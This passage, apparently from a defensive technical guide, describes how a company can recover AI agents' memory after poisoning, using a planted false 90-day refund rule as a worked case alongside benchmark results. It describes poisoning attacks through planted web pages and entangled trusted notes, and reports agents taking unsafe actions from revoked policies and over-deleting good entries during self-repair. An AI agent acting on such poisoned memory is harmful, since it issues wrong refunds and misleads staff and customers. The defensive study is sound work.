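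The poisoned entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry is a true note from a trusted source that also contains a harmful instruction. The best of the seven procedures tested deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It removed the poison in every class except the entangled one. If the classes are equal in size, it removed 80% of the poison, and would have scored 0.89 if it had kept every useful entry and let no poison return. The lower score would then mean that it also lost useful entries or let some poison return. Content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036, because most of this poison is plainly worded.

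Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the system tested on it, and acknowledges that the result is a self-evaluation. The refund company also couldn't copy the winning procedure exactly, because it would lose everything it learns from customers and couriers' websites, which is a lot. It could instead delete or recheck the entries that came from the planted page and from the sites that copied it. That works only if the software kept the page's label on each entry when the agent reworded it, as Louck recommends.

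No automatic procedure removed any of the entangled entries without destroying the true information in them. Suppose a colleague's note says that a courier collects at four and that refunds on its parcels don't need a supervisor's approval. Deleting the note loses the collection time, but keeping it leaves the false refund rule in place. The source label can't distinguish the two claims, because both have the same trusted source. Memorywire's recovery tool takes such entries out of use and leaves them for a person, who can check each claim separately and keep only the true one. This is easier than the original review, because the reviewer now knows something in the note is suspect. The shortened note is a new write, so it should go through the gate again.

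The same tool can list what it would delete before deleting anything, and its deletions can be reversed by default. Both features help in an emergency, when somebody may delete too much.

### Making sure a revoked entry stays out of use

Once someone finds the rule, the company should quarantine it, keeping it for investigators but preventing agents from retrieving it. Many memory products offer something similar called soft revocation, which marks an old fact as invalid but leaves it in the store.

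Shen and colleagues tested whether agents stop using facts marked in this way. In most of their nine scenarios, an old policy allows something harmful, such as a single reviewer approving a software release, and a new policy forbids it. They loaded both versions into five memory systems, either by writing the revocation directly or by supplying ordinary text from which the system had to infer it. An agent then asked a normal question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

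| System | Revocation written directly | Revocations recorded from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy, ranked first | 4 of 9 |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default, but returned it ranked first with one setting changed | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Kept no revoked policy | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Kept no revoked policy | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible | 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |

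In the two setups that returned the revoked policy, nine models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. A filter that removed revoked entries before the agent read them cut the rate to zero. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and the more capable models were not clearly safer.

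The mem0 result shows that changing a setting can remove this protection. On identical data, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials with the default setting, but took 341 with the setting changed. After revoking the 90-day rule, the refund company should search for it through every route its agents use and repeat the search after each software update. It should also restart any agent that loads its notes at the start of a session, because the rule may still be in that agent's context.

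Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that don't reveal which entries are revoked. When two retrieved facts conflict, it withholds the older one. This works when the company has replaced a policy, but it would be dangerous with a poisoned entry, because the guard would withhold the true 30-day rule, which is older than the false 90-day rule.

### Tracing what came from it

Blocking the rule doesn't block the summary or the procedures. In another test by Shen and colleagues, an agent acted on a revoked policy and the researchers saved its decision as a new entry. Later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even though the filter was still removing the revoked policy. When such decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for saving memories instead, Graphiti kept few of them, and the rate was 8% to 13%.

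The company therefore has to follow the links from the rule to everything that used it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes software that logs the identifiers of the memories, observations and tool calls behind each step an agent takes. The software links two entries if, for example, one supports the other or the agent merged one into the other. It doesn't treat an entry's later date as evidence that the error reached it. Missing links make the search stop too early, and false links lead the company to withdraw good entries.

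The way an agent reads its memory affects both errors. If it retrieves a few notes through a search tool, the log will show that it had the 90-day rule when it wrote the procedure for late returns. If it loads all its notes into every session, as HERMES does, it's hard to determine which ones influenced a new entry. Linking each new entry to everything in the context would connect the rule to everything the agent has saved since day 1. Linking each entry only to the notes the agent cites could miss the procedure for answering questions.

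How to handle a descendant depends on what it is. Li and colleagues' MemTX, the system that hides staged entries, revokes any belief derived from the bad entry. It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies so that it can rebuild them from the sources that are still valid. If an action can be reversed, MemTX logs that someone has to reverse it. Otherwise, it records the action as damage. MemTX classifies each kind of action as reversible or irreversible in advance, so it can't represent a refund that someone can cancel only until it settles.

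Li and colleagues checked this process on about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system. The checks exposed a fault in an earlier version of the process, which missed some descendants when an agent cancelled a group of writes. The final version left no recorded descendant active. The refund company should test its own tracing with a harmless false entry that has a few known descendants.

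The company should withdraw all the descendants before repairing any. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose this order in *MEMOREPAIR* so that agents can't use a bad procedure while someone is still rewriting the summary. They tested six ordinary memory systems after deleting, correcting or otherwise invalidating a source. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available, and over 92% of the agents' later action records relied on invalid information. MEMOREPAIR reduced both figures to zero, but this follows from its design, because the tests gave it a complete record of the links.

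### Delete, restore or trace

The company could delete only the false rule, restore the whole store from a snapshot (a saved copy) made just before day 1, or withdraw the rule and its descendants.

| Method | What the company loses | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Only the rule | The summary, both procedures and the 25 refunds |
| Restore the snapshot | Every good change since day 1 | The refunds and any copies outside the store |
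| Trace and withdraw | The true facts in the summary, until someone rebuilds it | The refunds and any descendants without a recorded link |

Deleting the rule takes seconds but barely changes what the agent does, because the agent still has the summary and a procedure for paying late refunds.

Restoring the snapshot removes the rule and every entry derived from it in that store, even those with no recorded link. But at 2,000 proposed writes a day, the company would lose most of 38,000 writes, including some that protect the company. For example, if a supervisor withdrew the temporary $300 limit on day 10, restoring the snapshot would bring it back. Restoring the snapshot also doesn't remove copies of the rule from the knowledge base or recover payments already made.

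Snapshots work much better when someone notices the fault at once. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, separate from MemTX, that saves a list of the active version of every entry before an update and restores the whole list if the update goes wrong. It was tested on 68 conversation histories with four kinds of fault, such as a write that only partly finished. In the hardest setting, a fault affected 16 of 64 active entries. MemTxn restored the full list in all 272 runs. Undoing only the entry the update was meant to change failed in all 136 runs with two of the fault types.

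These results are about damaged data, so they don't apply to a false rule that was stored intact. Something outside MemTxn also has to detect the fault and start the recovery. Cui and colleagues don't claim that MemTxn handles repeated or simultaneous faults. MemTxn's check on new entries, like Eywa's, would accept a rule copied accurately from a planted page.

Tracing is the best of the three methods for the day-20 case, but the company can also load the snapshot into a separate copy that no agent uses and compare it with the current store to see everything that has changed since day 1. Searching those changes for late spring returns might find a procedure that the recorded links don't lead to.

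The company might ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent read harmful content during an ordinary task. If it saved the content, the researchers gave one copy of the agent a later task and asked another copy to repair its memory. The repair request had the same neutral wording every time and didn't identify the bad entry.

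| Result | Average |
|---|---|
| Harmful content entered memory | 84.2% of all cases |
| The attack went on to cause its intended harm | 50.3% of all cases |
| The repair removed the harmful content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| The repair kept all the required good entries | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| The repair did both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

The agents were fairly good at removing the harmful content but often deleted or damaged good entries as well. At the refund company, an agent could remove the false rule but also delete the note about the $200 limit. Results also varied widely between setups. With the memory system A-MEM, repairs succeeded in 88% to 93% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 21% to 49% on HERMES. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per setup, and a language model judged most of the results, agreeing with human labels about 91% of the time. A more specific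 request might have led to better repairs. Even so, the deletions and edits an agent makes during clean-up should go through the same review as any others.

### Rebuilding summaries and indexes

After withdrawing the four entries, the company has to replace the useful ones. It should write the new summary from the original sale documents, because an edited version of the old one may keep a phrase that depended on the false rule. It also needs to update any saved answers and the search index, which may hold its own copy of the withdrawn text.

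Rebuilding everything may not be worth the cost. Zhao and colleagues give each possible repair a value *w* and a cost *c*, and choose the set with the highest total of

*w* − *λc*,

where *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. The set can include an entry only if it also includes every repair that the entry depends on. Suppose *λ* is 1, the new summary has a value of 2 and a cost of 3, and the procedure for answering questions has a value of 6 and a cost of 2. The summary alone isn't worth repairing, at −1, but the procedure needs it, and together they come to 3. The procedure for late returns has no valid source left, so it stays withdrawn.

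In one set of tests, this method restored 22.4% of the repairable entries after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more (24.6% and 48.8%). Corrections restore more because they supply a replacement that new entries can build on. The refund company should therefore delete the false rule and save the correct one with its source.

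An agent can still give a wrong answer after a bad entry has been correctly repaired. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, had agents list patients' medications from hospital records, then replaced one order with a version that had a different dose. Some agents reread the current records each time, while others worked from notes that the software updated after the change. The table shows how often agents running on two small models gave the new dose for 13 patients.

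| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the current records | 13 | 13 |
| Rebuild all the notes | 8 | 9 |
| Rebuild only the affected notes | 9 | 8 |
| Withdraw the affected notes without rebuilding | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the old notes in use | 0 | 0 |

In all 18 cases where an agent with rebuilt notes missed the new dose, the notes in its context included that dose. In 16 of them, the agent had already left out that medication before the change, so the repair probably wasn't the problem. Rereading had a smaller advantage when Chu also required the agent to list every other medication. In a later test planned in advance, none of the four main comparisons reached statistical significance, although agents that reread again gave the new dose every time.

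Chu also removed some records completely. In 288 later lists, no agent included a drug whose only source was a removed record. The software had already deleted the record or the notes based on it, so this result confirms that the deletion worked but doesn't show that agents can recognise withdrawn evidence on their own. The tests didn't include attacks on the agents.

Rebuilding only the affected notes took a fifth to a tenth as much text processing as rebuilding all of them. But with short records, making, repairing and using notes still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as much processing as rereading the records in the main processing test. With records of about 10,000 tokens, notes took less total processing than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Rereading only the relevant documents took less than either at every record length. The company's refund policy is short, so its agent should probably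 read the policy each time, which leaves no separate copy to repair.

### Notifying the people who relied on it

Repairing the memory doesn't correct what people already believe. The company should use its log of decisions to contact everyone who relied on the rule:

- The people responsible for the summary and procedures need to check the new versions.
- The reviewers who approved the rule need to know what they missed.
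- Staff who read the summary may still be telling customers that they have 90 days.
- Customers who were promised a late refund but haven't yet returned anything need an answer.

The last group may be larger than the 25 customers who received refunds. A manager has to decide whether to honour those promises. If the company does, it should record each one as an exception for that order, so that the agent doesn't infer a new general rule from them.

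The company should also notify any other teams that copied the rule. The notice should give the false text, the correct text and the dates the rule was active, so that those teams can search their own records.

### Expiry dates and scheduled re-approval

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad entry that nobody finds. The spring-sale rule could expire when the last valid refund period ends, even if everyone still believes it.

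The expiry date has to stay with the entry when the agent rewrites it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a document says that a payment procedure is valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier's preference without the date, and on July 13 it sends a payment to an obsolete account. The software should store the date in a separate field and give anything derived from the entry the same date or an earlier one. It also has to check the date whenever an agent reads the entry, because the revocations in mem0 were expiry dates, and mem0 stopped enforcing them after one setting changed.

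memorywire can also expire entries that agents haven't retrieved for a given number of days, but this could remove the wrong ones. Agents may retrieve the false refund rule every day and the $200 limit only rarely.

What happens when an entry expires should depend on the effect of losing it. A permission or exception can lapse automatically, because the agent then goes back to the stricter rule, while a limit should stay in force until someone decides whether to remove it, because removing it gives the agent more freedom.

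Rules without a natural end date can come up for re-approval on a schedule. If the company has 3,000 such rules and reviews each one every 90 days, it adds about 33 reviews a day, or just over an hour of work at two minutes each. How much this helps depends on the reviewers. If each review independently catches a false rule with probability *d*, and nothing else reveals it, the rule survives for an average of

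90 / *d* days.

A false rule would last about 113 days on average with strong reviewers who catch 80% of false rules, but 450 days with weak ones who catch 20%. In practice, weak reviewers could do even worse, because a rule looks more trustworthy once someone has approved it. Each re-approval should therefore require a new reason.

The company should review an entry before its scheduled date if the evidence for it changes. If an approved rule cites the written refund policy, a change to that policy should immediately send the rule back to a reviewer. The software can detect the change by comparing the policy's current hash with the one it saved at approval. Until the reviewer decides, the agent can read the new policy directly.
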